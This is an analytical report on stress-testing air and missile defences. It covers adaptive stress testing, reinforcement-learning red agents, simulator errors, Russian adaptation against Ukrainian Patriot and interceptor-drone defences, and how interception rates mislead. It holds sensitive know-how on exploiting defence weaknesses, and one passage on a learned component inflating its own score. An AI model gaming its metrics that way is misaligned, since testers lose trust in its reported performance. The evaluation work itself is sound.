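Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a loop in which a search program chooses disturbances one step at a time, and the simulator returns how likely each one was and whether the system failed. The search program needs no access to the internals of the simulator or the system.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. The search received a reward for each near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If none occurred, it received a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. At every step, it also received the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' actions. Adding logarithms is the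 same as multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in a near collision, the one with the highest total is the most likely.

The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, running 2,000 simulated encounters from each, or 200,000 in all. In random simulations of a later prototype, near collisions occurred in about 1.7 encounters in 10,000, a rate that would produce about 35 in 200,000 encounters. The 18 per cent is the share of searches that succeeded, not the share of encounters that ended in a near collision, so comparing it with the random rate makes the search look about a thousand times better and overstates its advantage. For the other 82 positions, nobody can tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

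In some of the failures involving three aircraft, the system directed all of them to climb at the same rate, so they came together without gaining vertical separation. This fault arose because the aircraft coordinated in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can expose real design errors. Air-defence batteries that coordinate in pairs to divide up targets could have a similar problem.

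Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older collision-avoidance system did. Air-defence testers could use this after a software update to look for raids that the old version stopped and the new one lets through. Such losses could go unnoticed in an average if the update improved performance elsewhere.

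Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly and to find failures that no system could avoid. An example of an unavoidable failure would be not stopping a drone that first appears 50 metres from its target. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

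Using likelihood in the reward is also questionable when the opponent is hostile. Some near collisions in the 2018 study required a pilot to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft. The study treats these near collisions as extremely rare, and even rarer in reality than in its simulator, which left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. An attacking drone could make the same manoeuvre every time. For air defence, it would make more sense to score each attack by the resources the enemy would use up, and to exclude only attacks that the enemy's weapons physically cannot carry out.

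### Opponents that learn

Reinforcement learning can also produce a red agent, a program that learns by repeated trial how to beat a defence. Sitorus and colleagues trained one to cause collisions with a ship that had an automatic collision-avoidance system. The agent steered two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times, and caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. It had trained on these situations, so the result does not show how it would perform in new ones. In at least two of the 100, the other ships were probably too slow or badly placed for any collision.

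The experimenters then changed the ship's response from turning right to turning left. The same agent now succeeded in only 19 situations, but after more training against both versions, it succeeded in 55. Testers who reran only the old agent would have reported that the change cut collisions by 72 per cent, although most of that gain disappeared once the agent adapted. Testers therefore need a retrained opponent as well as the old attacks when they retest an air defence after an update. Retraining takes a lot of computing time, since each original training run generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

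The results also depended on the learning method. The three methods averaged 66.8, 65.2 and 51.8 per cent over five training runs each. But in one situation only the weakest method caused a collision, because it turned more sharply. A red team that uses only one learning method may therefore miss weaknesses that another would find.

Learned red agents have also done well against automated network defenders. In *Trident* (2026), a language model with seven billion parameters planned attacks on two simulated networks whose defenders had been developed with reinforcement learning. On one network, it cut the defenders' score by over 99 per cent and learned to avoid decoys. On the other, it cut the score by an average of 628 per cent. The fall can exceed 100 per cent because the score can go below zero, so the figure does not mean that six times as many computers were lost. Neither result shows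 how the attacker would perform on a real network.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that a learned attacker significantly lowered the scores of all the defenders tested. In the same paper, scores also depended heavily on the simulator's settings. A defender that followed handwritten rules averaged −6,147 with perfect alerts, but −61,653 with false and missed alerts at a rate of 1 per cent, not far above the roughly −81,000 for doing nothing.

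Defences can look much better against attackers that don't learn. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulated attack by ten drones that followed preset patterns, such as weaving or random movement. The defence intercepted all ten in the run chosen as representative. This is reasonable evidence that the defence does not depend on attackers taking the quickest route, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against drones that could learn from each interception.

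### Errors in the simulator

A small error in a simulator hardly affects an average over random runs, but it can produce most of the failures that a search finds. Suppose the simulator wrongly loses a radar track whenever two drones cross in a certain way, and this causes false failures in 0.2 per cent of scenarios. An interception rate of 90 per cent would change by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if real failures occur in only 0.1 per cent of scenarios, and a search finds both kinds equally easily, two thirds of the failures it reports will be false. A learning opponent may find only the false ones if they earn a higher reward.

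A defence can also exploit errors in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trained a model entirely in simulation to decide which drones to stop first, then compared it with handwritten rules over hundreds of simulated attacks. A defender trained and tested in the same simulator could succeed partly because the simulated drones behave in ways that real drones do not.

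Field tests can show which failures found in simulation are real. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), an automated search found six apparent faults in the control software of small drones, and field tests reproduced four. The other two came from differences between simulation and reality in how the drones handled virtual boundaries and emergency procedures. These results show why simulated failures need confirmation, though six faults are too few to estimate how often such failures are real.

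When field tests are impractical, testers can compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes errors specific to one simulator, but not those that all three share, such as a wrong estimate of an enemy jammer's power. It may also discard a real failure that only the most detailed simulator can represent.

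Sorokin and colleagues combined a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. The simple simulator can produce false failures, which waste time, or miss real ones, which is worse. They trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one whenever the classifier's confidence was low. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. All of these failures occurred in the detailed simulator, but nobody checked them on a road.

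Results from the real system can also guide the search. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that failures found in a simulator often do not occur in the real world. Its method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then chooses the next tests. Across driving and robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. Missile-defence testers could use a similar approach to choose which simulated raids to repeat in flight tests, although a few flights a year would provide very little data for correcting the simulator's predictions.

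### Tactics the simulator leaves out

A search can combine the features in its scenario space in ways no tester thought of, but it cannot add new ones. If simulated drones never fly below 50 metres, the search will not find a weakness at 20 metres. If the simulator has no model of a cyber attack, the search cannot discover that a ten-second delay in the radar data would let a raid through. A human red team can question these limits, which is one reason to keep people involved even when software runs the attacks.

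Enemy behaviour is usually the hardest part to model. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), which describes a simulated drone-detection system, checked its civilian flight paths against real traffic and found a close match. It could not do the same for hostile flights, and it reports that no public data exist on real coordinated swarms. A simple statistical method alone was 99.5 per cent accurate on the simulated swarm formations, so these may be much easier to tell apart than real ones.

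*White paper* (2026), on the use of civilian research in defence, calls the search method directly transferable but lists jamming, false signals and the loss of sensors as next steps. Search tools built for cars and ships can therefore help find bad combinations of speed and distance, but more work is needed on the conditions an enemy would deliberately create.

Military simulators have similar gaps. The US Navy and Air Force use the Joint Simulation Environment for tests and training that are too complex, too crowded with threats or too secret for an open-air range. DOT&E says the simulator needs more friendly and enemy platforms, emitters and types of weapon before it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. It also needs advanced cyber threats. Until someone adds network intrusions, a search in the simulator could not find an attack that combines them with missiles.

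### The simulations that missile defence lacks

The US missile-defence network has no accredited model of Patriot, one of its main weapons against shorter-range missiles. DOT&E says independent accreditation of the agency's models has sped up, but it still considers the gaps significant. It wants the Army to develop models of Patriot and LTAMDS that connect properly to the agency's ground tests, and to fully fund their verification, validation and accreditation. Without an accredited Patriot model, a simulated raid cannot give dependable evidence about what Patriot would stop after other weapons had missed.

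The agency had also been developing the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-Level Simulation, an all-digital simulation of the whole network. The agency removed its funding in fiscal year 2024, and none was restored the following year. DOT&E says that the network's effectiveness cannot be fully assessed without such a tool, and recommends that the agency fund and develop one. DOT&E does not give the agency's reason for the cut.

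Some failures occur only when one weapon system hands a target to another, so the agency needs a complete end-to-end simulation. It could reasonably argue for accrediting the parts first, because a simulation built from unaccredited parts would give precise but unreliable results, but it would still need the complete simulation afterwards. For now, a search for raids that exploit those handovers would have to run on real-time laboratory equipment, at about 1,000 ten-minute raids a week and without an accredited model of Patriot.

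## How an enemy adapts in wartime

US testers still lack an accredited model of Patriot, but Ukrainian crews use the real system against Russia, which changes its weapons between attacks. The war therefore offers evidence that a simulator or test range cannot supply. That evidence is hard to interpret, because several things change at once and both governments withhold information. Most of the defences used in the war either do not use machine learning or come from makers who do not say whether they do.

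### What changes in war

War differs from a peacetime evaluation in at least seven ways that matter to a learned component.

| Peacetime evaluation | War | Effect on a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers' methods stay the same within a round | The enemy learns from every attack | A weakness that one drone finds by luck can become the usual method of attack |
| One or two kinds of target | Missiles, drones and decoys arrive together | The model meets combinations that its training data did not contain |
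| Every sensor works | Damage and wear put some sensors out of action | The model's inputs have gaps, but it may still give confident answers |
| Enough interceptors for the test | Interceptors are scarce | A model that learned with full magazines recommends too many shots |
| Rested crews | Crews work night after night | Operators check advice less carefully, so more of the model's errors reach the weapon |
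| Controlled airspace | Civilian and friendly aircraft may be nearby | A rare misclassification can kill the people the defence protects |
| Targets resemble the training examples | Weapons, tactics and seasons change | Accuracy falls although the model stays the same |

Russia deliberately mixes weapons in its attacks. A large attack on Kyiv typically opens with drones and cruise missiles that saturate the defences and distract radar operators, followed by a dozen or more ballistic missiles, according to a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported in its review of October 2025 that Russia also times attacks using information on where Ukraine's launchers are and how long they take to reload. A model that assigns interceptors to targets could fail against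 such an attack even if it classified every object correctly. If it had trained only on raids in which all the weapons arrived at once, it might fire its last ready interceptors at the drones and have none loaded for the ballistic missiles.

Equipment also breaks down. USAID OIG's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), from the US aid agency's inspector general, lists equipment that American and partner technicians returned to full working order between April and June 2026, including seven Patriot items, seven items from the older HAWK air-defence system and 13 radars, mostly artillery-locating types. The list does not separate battle damage from wear. Ukraine relies on workshops abroad for the most complex Patriot repairs, so a broken part can leave a gap in the defences for some time. A model that combines several sensors therefore needs tests with each sensor missing, including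 some in which a sensor fails during a raid.

Russia usually sends 100 to 200 drones a night and several hundred in a large attack, according to Adevărul's *Rusia își dotează dronele Shahed cu sisteme de bruiaj*, which relays a Business Insider report. Crews who face these attacks for months are probably more tired than any test crew, but public accounts do not measure how fatigue affects their use of AI advice.

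The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about civilian air traffic, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022. A classifier trained on combat data from the war would have been trained on very few examples of airliners. If another country bought it to protect a busy airport, the buyer would have to test it again for the most serious error there, which is classifying an airliner as a threat.

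### Ballistic missiles that change course

The 2025 reports mainly concern two missiles, Russia's Iskander-M, which has a range of about 500 kilometres, and North Korea's similar KN-23. Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told the Associated Press that Patriot is the only system Ukraine has that can stop the Iskander-M (*Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, 2026).

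Ihnat had said in May 2025 that Russian missiles were now manoeuvring in flight and carrying radar decoys, which made it harder for Patriot's software to calculate where to intercept them. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency later confirmed the problem. The agency's finding appeared in USAID OIG's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), an earlier report in the same series. In the two examples it gave, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July.

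A late turn matters because the interceptor is flying towards a predicted point. If the missile accelerates sideways at a for t seconds, it ends up ½at² from where it would have been without the turn. An acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity, moves it 100 metres in two seconds. Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has to collide with its target, so it must detect the turn and correct for it in that time.

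It is not publicly known whether any of Patriot's prediction software uses machine learning, so the sequence is evidence of how an enemy adapts, not of a machine learning failure. But a learned tracker could have the same problem, because it would probably predict smooth paths if every missile in its training data flew one.

The best-known figures come from the Financial Times, which found that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025) says the analysis used Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Center for Information Resilience, a London research group. *Iskander*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses a dataset by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk and covers longer periods.

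Racurs' *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет* gives NATO's interception figures for May 2026, and Censor.NET's *Air defense intercepted nearly 5,300 missiles and drones in June, almost 90%* gives the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's for June 2026. 24 Kanal's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026) reports a Kyiv Post count for the autumn.

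| Period | Share stopped | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to summer | 16% | 20 of 128 (RUSI) |
| June to September 2025 | 37% | 67 of 179 (RUSI) |
| August 2025 | 37% | Financial Times analysis (The Moscow Times) |
| September 2025 | 6% | Financial Times analysis (The Moscow Times) |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 18% | 14 of 78 (RUSI) |
| May 2026 | 17% | NATO data (Racurs) |
| June 2026 | 40% | Mass attacks only (Censor.NET) |
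| September to late November 2026 | 8% | 26 of an estimated 331, including hypersonic missiles (24 Kanal) |

The rows come from different counts and do not form one consistent series. Even for a single month, August 2025, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calculated 44 per cent instead of 37. In the last row, the number of launches is an estimate by OSINT Frontline Data Lab, because the air force did not publish a total.

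With those cautions in mind, September 2025 looks more like the end of an unusually good summer than the collapse of a steady defence. The interception rate had been about 16 per cent earlier in the year, and it returned to about 18 per cent in October. The summer's results also depended on a few nights. RUSI found that six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions, while Ukraine stopped no ballistic missiles in 36 of the 50 attacks.

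The September figure also depends on very few missiles. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240 per cent more than in September, which implies about 32 in September. At a rate of 6 per cent, Ukraine intercepted about two of them. In one summer engagement, it shot down all eight Iskanders. One more engagement with the same result would have raised September's rate to 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

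The change in the missiles may still be real, since American and Ukrainian officials both described it before September. But it did not defeat Patriot permanently. In January 2026, Ihnat reported a raid in which Ukraine shot down 14 of 18 ballistic missiles, according to Tiền Phong's *Quan chức Ukraine nói hệ thống Patriot bắn hạ 14 tên lửa*. On 15 June, Ukraine stopped half of the ballistic missiles in a much larger attack. On the night of 5 July, it stopped none of 23 Iskander-Ms. The Spokesman-Review's *Ukraine fails to halt Russian barrage as Zelensky blames partners* reports that it also stopped none of 28 ballistic and hypersonic missiles on 5 August.

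### Other explanations for the fall

RUSI examined three explanations for the decline in 2025. One is a steeper flight path. A missile that climbs higher comes down faster, which leaves the defence less time and lets the missile turn harder. The force available for turning depends on the pressure of the air flow,

q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v the missile's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the force. A steep path costs range, but many of the recent targets were within 200 kilometres of Russian-held territory. RUSI considers this explanation plausible but not certain, because the PAC-3 has performed well in tests against faster missiles. The older PAC-2 interceptors, which Ukraine also uses, may be more vulnerable to sharp turns.

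Better decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade more closely. The Iskander can release six decoys, and new software might make their signals more convincing to an interceptor's radar. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this beyond the reports.

It gave less weight to larger salvos as an explanation, partly because Ukraine seemed to stop a higher share of Iskanders when Russia fired more of them. That may simply be because Russia, according to Bloomberg's analysis, often sends fewer than ten missiles against places without advanced defences and saves its large salvos for Kyiv, which has Patriot batteries.

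Russia can lower the national interception rate by choosing different targets, even if the missiles and interceptors stay the same. Suppose Patriot stops 60 per cent of the missiles aimed at defended cities and nothing stops missiles aimed elsewhere. If 60 per cent of missiles go to defended cities, the national rate is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If Russia sends only 10 per cent there the next month, the rate falls to 6 per cent. These invented figures show that target choice alone could produce a fall as large as the one in September 2025. It is probably not the whole explanation, because RUSI also found a downward trend in places known to have Patriot launchers.

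A shortage of interceptors explains much of the record for 2026. President Zelensky said that Ukraine needs to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month but receives about 150 Patriot missiles a year from the United States (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). If Ukraine had no other supply and every interceptor hit, it could stop about 12 of the 150, or 8 per cent. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives an interception rate of 7 per cent for October. The two figures are close partly by chance, since Ukraine also gets interceptors from European stocks, deliveries are irregular and some shots miss. But the calculation shows that a shortage could produce such a low rate even if Patriot can hit the missiles.

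The timing also supports this explanation. Bloomberg found that interception rates broadly rose when Zelensky announced new deliveries. In August 2026 he said that supplies from partners had fallen to a third of their 2025 level. He blamed political decisions, saying the partners still had missiles. The Spokesman-Review attributes the shortage partly to the heavy use of Patriot missiles in the war with Iran. The shortage explains 2025 less well, although deliveries had already slowed by that autumn.

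To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know whether a battery could reach each missile, whether it fired and whether the interceptor missed. Ukraine has good reasons to keep these records secret, but its suppliers need them. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reports that Patriot uses algorithms to tune its performance against particular weapons. According to a Financial Times source cited by the Russian portal Mail.ru in *Перехватывают все меньше ракет, а ключевые объекты уничтожены*, Ukraine sends performance data to the Pentagon and the manufacturers, but this process has not kept up with Russia's changes. A learned component would depend on the same slow exchange, because nobody can retrain it on a new flight path without recordings of that path.

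### Drones, jammers and interceptors

Drone attack and defence have changed faster, and machine learning has a clearer role in them. Ukraine first defended itself against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, with heavy machine guns, jamming and occasional missiles, as Varenikova recounts in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*. Jammers can block the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate or the radio link to its pilot.

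Designers counter jamming in two main ways. One is to fit antennas that suppress a jammer's signal, which helps a weapon keep its satellite navigation. Russia has fitted them to both drones and missiles. The other is to use guidance that needs no outside signal, which is harder to jam. Varenikova describes Ukrainian weapons whose software locks on to the target during the final approach and completes the attack without further help from a person. An interceptor drone with this terminal guidance can lose its radio link in the last seconds and still hit its target.

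Ukraine began looking for purpose-built interceptor drones in April 2024, when Brave1, the government technology cluster, held a competition. Defence24's *Race for the skies* says entrants had to engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. Adevărul puts the propeller-driven Shahed's top speed at about 185 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that only just met the requirement might not have caught one. Ukraine began using interceptors on a large scale in August 2025, but people steered them and they had no AI.

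AI guidance followed that November. SkyFall, which makes the P1-Sun interceptor, told Varenikova that its drones had since made dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shaheds, among thousands of interceptions. Fifty hits among 5,000, for example, would be 1 per cent. Most of Ukraine's success against drones in that period therefore does not show that AI guidance works. Human pilots still controlled the crucial parts of an attack.

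Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the number of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled since the start of 2026. But Ukraine had also sent twice as many interceptors to the front, so kills per interceptor may not have changed.

In 2025 Russia responded to interceptor drones by trying rear-facing cameras that show an operator whether an interceptor is following. It also armed some drones with air-to-air missiles to attack the helicopters that hunt them. It later put jammers on the back of some Shaheds to disrupt the interceptors' links. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister played down the jammers, and American analysts called the early results mixed. Russian reconnaissance drones have also begun to carry net guns, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*.

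Russia's most effective response to Ukraine's interceptors has been to use faster drones. Defence24 estimates that Russia is making about 5,800 attack drones a month in 2026, of which roughly 3,000 have jet engines. In Defense News' *Ukraine is building a patchwork antiballistic defense, one stopgap at a time* (2026), a manager at the interceptor maker Grim Tech said that Russia now attacks Kyiv almost entirely with jet-powered Shaheds because Ukraine's interceptors had stopped around 90 per cent of the older ones, though he has an interest in a high figure. Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026) reports that a third of the jet-powered drones evaded interception in October.

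*Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster attack drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Speed alone cannot explain a tenfold cut, because the drone would have to fly at about 1,850 kilometres an hour. The six-second cases probably also involve drones that fly low or that the crew notices late. Ukraine is preparing to mass-produce a faster interceptor, which has already shot down its first jet-powered drones.

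The drone and missile contests also affect each other. Defense News reports that jet-powered drones force Ukraine to use scarce and expensive missiles while it is trying to save Patriot ammunition for ballistic missiles. A red team that tests drone defence separately from missile defence would miss this weakness.

### Testing at the front

Ukrainian developers can test an interceptor on a replica, try it in combat and use the recordings to improve the next version. Varenikova watched one test in a forest clearing, where a SkyFall crew launched a lightweight copy of a Shahed and sent an AI-guided interceptor after it. SkyFall holds these exercises regularly but could never launch enough replicas to train the system fully, so it trained the model on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. Brave1 says dozens of companies are using those videos to teach their systems to recognise Shaheds.

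This solves much of the surrogate problem. The videos show the real drone in cloud, darkness and winter light, through the cameras that crews use. The enemy also chooses when and how to attack, and nobody can call off the attack if the system performs badly. Developers can learn within days that a new jammer works against their product, while a peacetime range might not have a copy for years.

But videos of interceptions are a biased sample. They mostly show drones that an interceptor got close to, while a drone that flew too fast or too low may have left no recording. A model trained on them learns most about the targets that Ukraine can already stop. If most of the 10,000 videos show propeller-driven drones, a high score on a random selection of the videos would reveal little about how the model performs against jet-powered drones.

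Testers can reduce this problem by splitting the videos by date. They could train a model on everything recorded up to the end of March, then test it separately on videos from April, May and June. If it recognises 95 per cent of drones in April, 90 in May and 75 in June, they know roughly how fast it is going out of date. A random split would mix the months and hide the decline.

Front-line trials also lack controls. Suppose an old and a new interceptor both hit 80 per cent of targets on clear nights and 40 per cent in fog. If crews fly the old one equally often in both conditions, it hits 60 per cent. If they save the new one for clear nights and fly it in fog only a tenth of the time, it hits 76 per cent. The new interceptor appears to be 16 percentage points better, although the two are equally good. The same error arises when the best crews get the newest equipment. Commanders could avoid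 this error by choosing at random which type to launch when both are available and recording every launch, including failures. They may reasonably refuse if they already believe that one type works better and a city is under attack.

Records are incomplete for a similar reason. A crew has little time during a raid to note why an interceptor missed, and a company has more reason to publish videos of hits than of misses. A brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November 2026 shows that such a shootdown is possible, but not how many other attempts failed.

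A failed test at the front can kill people, whereas one on a range loses only a target. An interceptor that loses its target may fall on a city with its explosive charge. Faster automation also leaves less time to stop a mistake. LB.ua reports that the Dutch company Intelic, whose command software Ukraine is already introducing, argues that automation is safer overall because human communication can add several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. This could be true in Ukraine's closed airspace but false above a busy airport. Varenikova also reports that SkyFall is quietly testing software that recognises people, where a misclassification has quite different consequences.

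Ukraine and its allies do not learn everything from each other. According to USAID OIG's 2026 report, secrecy rules sometimes prevent American trainers from fully explaining to Ukrainian students why US training prescribes certain tactics. A crew that does not know the reason for a tactic will find it harder to judge when a change in the enemy's weapons has made it obsolete.

### The Pentagon's search for Ukraine-like conditions

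The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, tried to reproduce part of this experience in Alaska in June 2025. Five companies brought drones and radio prototypes to a remote range near Fort Wainwright for four days, while a government team simulated enemy jamming of navigation and control links. Most of the companies were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025).

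The systems struggled at first to keep hold of targets and follow their routes, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several companies had made progress by the fourth day, which mattered more to DIU than the first results. Its officials wanted to see whether engineers could find out what had gone wrong and return the next morning with something better.

The Alaska trial's method would suit interceptor drones, which also depend on navigation and radio links, though the trial did not test an air defence. It imitated how a company adapts in wartime better than how an enemy does. Albon's account does not describe jammer crews who studied each day's successes and changed their methods overnight. Unless the crews adapt too, a company can improve simply by fixing faults that any jammer would expose.

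Access to ranges is the larger obstacle. Most small companies have nowhere to fly under realistic jamming, and any test that interferes with satellite navigation or communications needs approval. The Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission each have their own rules. The rules are justified because a jammer that disrupts a test drone can also disrupt an airliner. In the summer of 2025, DIU set up a Range Strike Group to identify the obstacles and recommend changes, but the group was still defining the problem that July. DIU had also announced Project G.I., a competition for selected companies to demonstrate drones to military operators under disrupted communications. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska trial, wanted engineers to test in the field with soldiers "all the time".

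### How much a red team can imitate

A peacetime red team can reproduce the basic way an enemy attacks, learns and adapts, provided it learns only from what an enemy could observe. If it sees the defender's classification scores after every round, it may improve faster than a real enemy could.

The defenders' speed of response then becomes something to measure. Suppose an enemy introduces a new kind of drone every 12 weeks. The defence stops 50 per cent of them until its developers update the model, and 80 per cent afterwards. If the update takes eight weeks, the average over the cycle is

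(8 × 50 + 4 × 80) / 12 = 60 per cent.

If the update takes four weeks, the average rises to 70 per cent. A better model that stops 85 per cent after an eight-week update would average about 62 per cent. In this example, halving the delay helps more than improving the model, but developers could lose that benefit if they save the time by skipping the tests that catch a bad update.

Testers can easily add other wartime conditions by switching off a radar, not replacing interceptors between rounds, or keeping a crew on duty for several nights. They can also save one new type of target for the last round, which is easier with parametric targets, whose features testers can adjust.

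The number of attacks is much harder to imitate. Defence24 reports that Russia launched more than 41,500 Shaheds in the first seven months of 2026, or about 196 a day. Suppose 10 per cent of an existing type get through and Russia is testing whether a modified type gets through 15 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need to launch about 690 of each, assuming independent results. At 196 a day, that would take about a week. A red team with 50 drones of each type would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if the modified type got through about 33 per cent of the time. A red team that size can find serious weaknesses, but not the small improvements an enemy accumulates over hundreds of nights.

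A state can also spend far more on adaptation than any red team. Russia replaced propellers with jet engines on a large share of its attack drones, which required factories to build them as well as a new design.

Some pressures depend on real consequences. Testers can limit a crew to 12 interceptors a month, but the crew knows that nobody will die if it saves one for later.

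## What interception rates prove, in tests and in combat

Armed forces usually describe a defence's performance by its interception rate, the share of attacking weapons it stops. Ukraine's published rates varied widely, partly because analysts divided by different totals. A reader who doesn't know the total can't tell whether a rate of 90 per cent is good.

### Four denominators

In a hypothetical raid of 100 missiles, 15 break up or fall short and 25 head for empty ground, leaving 60 that threaten something worth protecting. The batteries engage 50 of the 60, meaning they fire at least one interceptor at each, and cannot reach the other 10. They use 90 interceptors and stop 40 missiles, so 20 of the 60 get through.

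| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What the rate helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons launched | 40 / 100 | 40% | How much of the attack the defence stopped |
| Weapons judged threatening | 40 / 60 | 67% | How well it protected the targets |
| Weapons engaged | 40 / 50 | 80% | How well it worked once a battery fired |
| Interceptors fired | 40 / 90 | 44% | How fast it uses up its stock |

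An official could also truthfully say that 80 per cent of the missiles did no damage, because only 20 of the 100 hit anything. But 40 of those 80 would have missed without any defence.

A battery can raise its interception rate for engaged missiles by declining difficult shots. Suppose ten of the 50 engaged missiles were difficult to hit, and the crews stopped only two of them. If the crews had ignored all ten, they would have stopped 38 of 40, or 95 per cent, but 22 missiles would have got through instead of 20.

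The count of threatening weapons has a different flaw, because it often comes from the defence's own prediction of where each missile will land. If the software wrongly judges five of the 60 to be harmless, the reported rate rises from 67 per cent (40 out of 60) to 73 per cent (40 out of 55). A learned component that makes this error improves its own score. Testers can prevent this by taking the landing points from an independent record.

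The choice of denominator caused a dispute after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that the US Army claimed a perfect record for Patriot, while one of the Army's own reports listed nine interceptions and 23 Iraqi missile launches. Dividing the nine interceptions by all 23 launches gives a rate of 39 per cent instead of 100 per cent. The lower figure doesn't show that Patriot missed 14 times, because crews have no reason to fire at a missile that threatens nothing.

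### What a few trials support

Even with an agreed denominator, a short run of successes proves less than it seems to. If a defence stops each weapon with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Statisticians find the lowest value of p that a perfect record still supports by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 successes in a row, the 95 per cent one-sided lower bound on the interception rate is 86 per cent, because a defence with a lower true rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. A single failure would lower the bound considerably.

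| Trials | Lower bound with no failures | Lower bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 82% | 72% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

Even if every shot had worked, the 15 to 30 chances to intercept a drone at Falcon Peak 26.2 could have supported a lower bound of only 82 to 90 per cent on the interception rate. The true rate may be much higher, but 20 flights alone cannot support a programme's claim of 99 per cent.

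Deciding which trials count can change the bound as much as flying more trials. Suppose a defence misses once in 20 trials, and the sponsor declares the miss invalid because the target behaved oddly. Excluding that trial leaves 19 successes in 19 trials and raises the bound from 78 to 85 per cent. The sponsor may be right about the target, so the testers should write the rules for invalid trials before the first flight.

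The trials must also be independent, as with repeated cyber attacks. If each night's weather makes all ten of that night's shots succeed or all ten fail, 30 successes over three nights count as only three observations, and the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the interception rate falls from 90 to 37 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the threat tested. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* recommends planning tests statistically and combining data from several independent events to make the most of scarce resources. But combined data can hide how little evidence there is about each threat. If a defence stops all 20 targets in a programme with five each of four types, the overall bound is 86 per cent, but the bound for each type is 55 per cent.

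### The enemy's choice of attack

An average interception rate depends on the mix of attacks, and in war the enemy chooses the mix. Suppose a defence stops 98 per cent of cruise missiles, 95 per cent of propeller-driven drones and 50 per cent of jet-powered drones. The average over equal numbers of each is 81 per cent. If the testers expect a mix of 60 per cent cruise missiles, 30 per cent propeller-driven drones and 10 per cent jet-powered drones, they will report 92 per cent. An enemy who learns about the weakness will send only jet-powered drones, and the defence will stop 50 per cent of them.

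An attacker may soon learn which type of weapon gets through most often. If he sends ten of each of three types, he can expect about five jet-powered drones to get through and probably no more than one or two of the other 20 weapons. If he then sends 30 jet-powered drones in his next raid, 15 would get through instead of about six.

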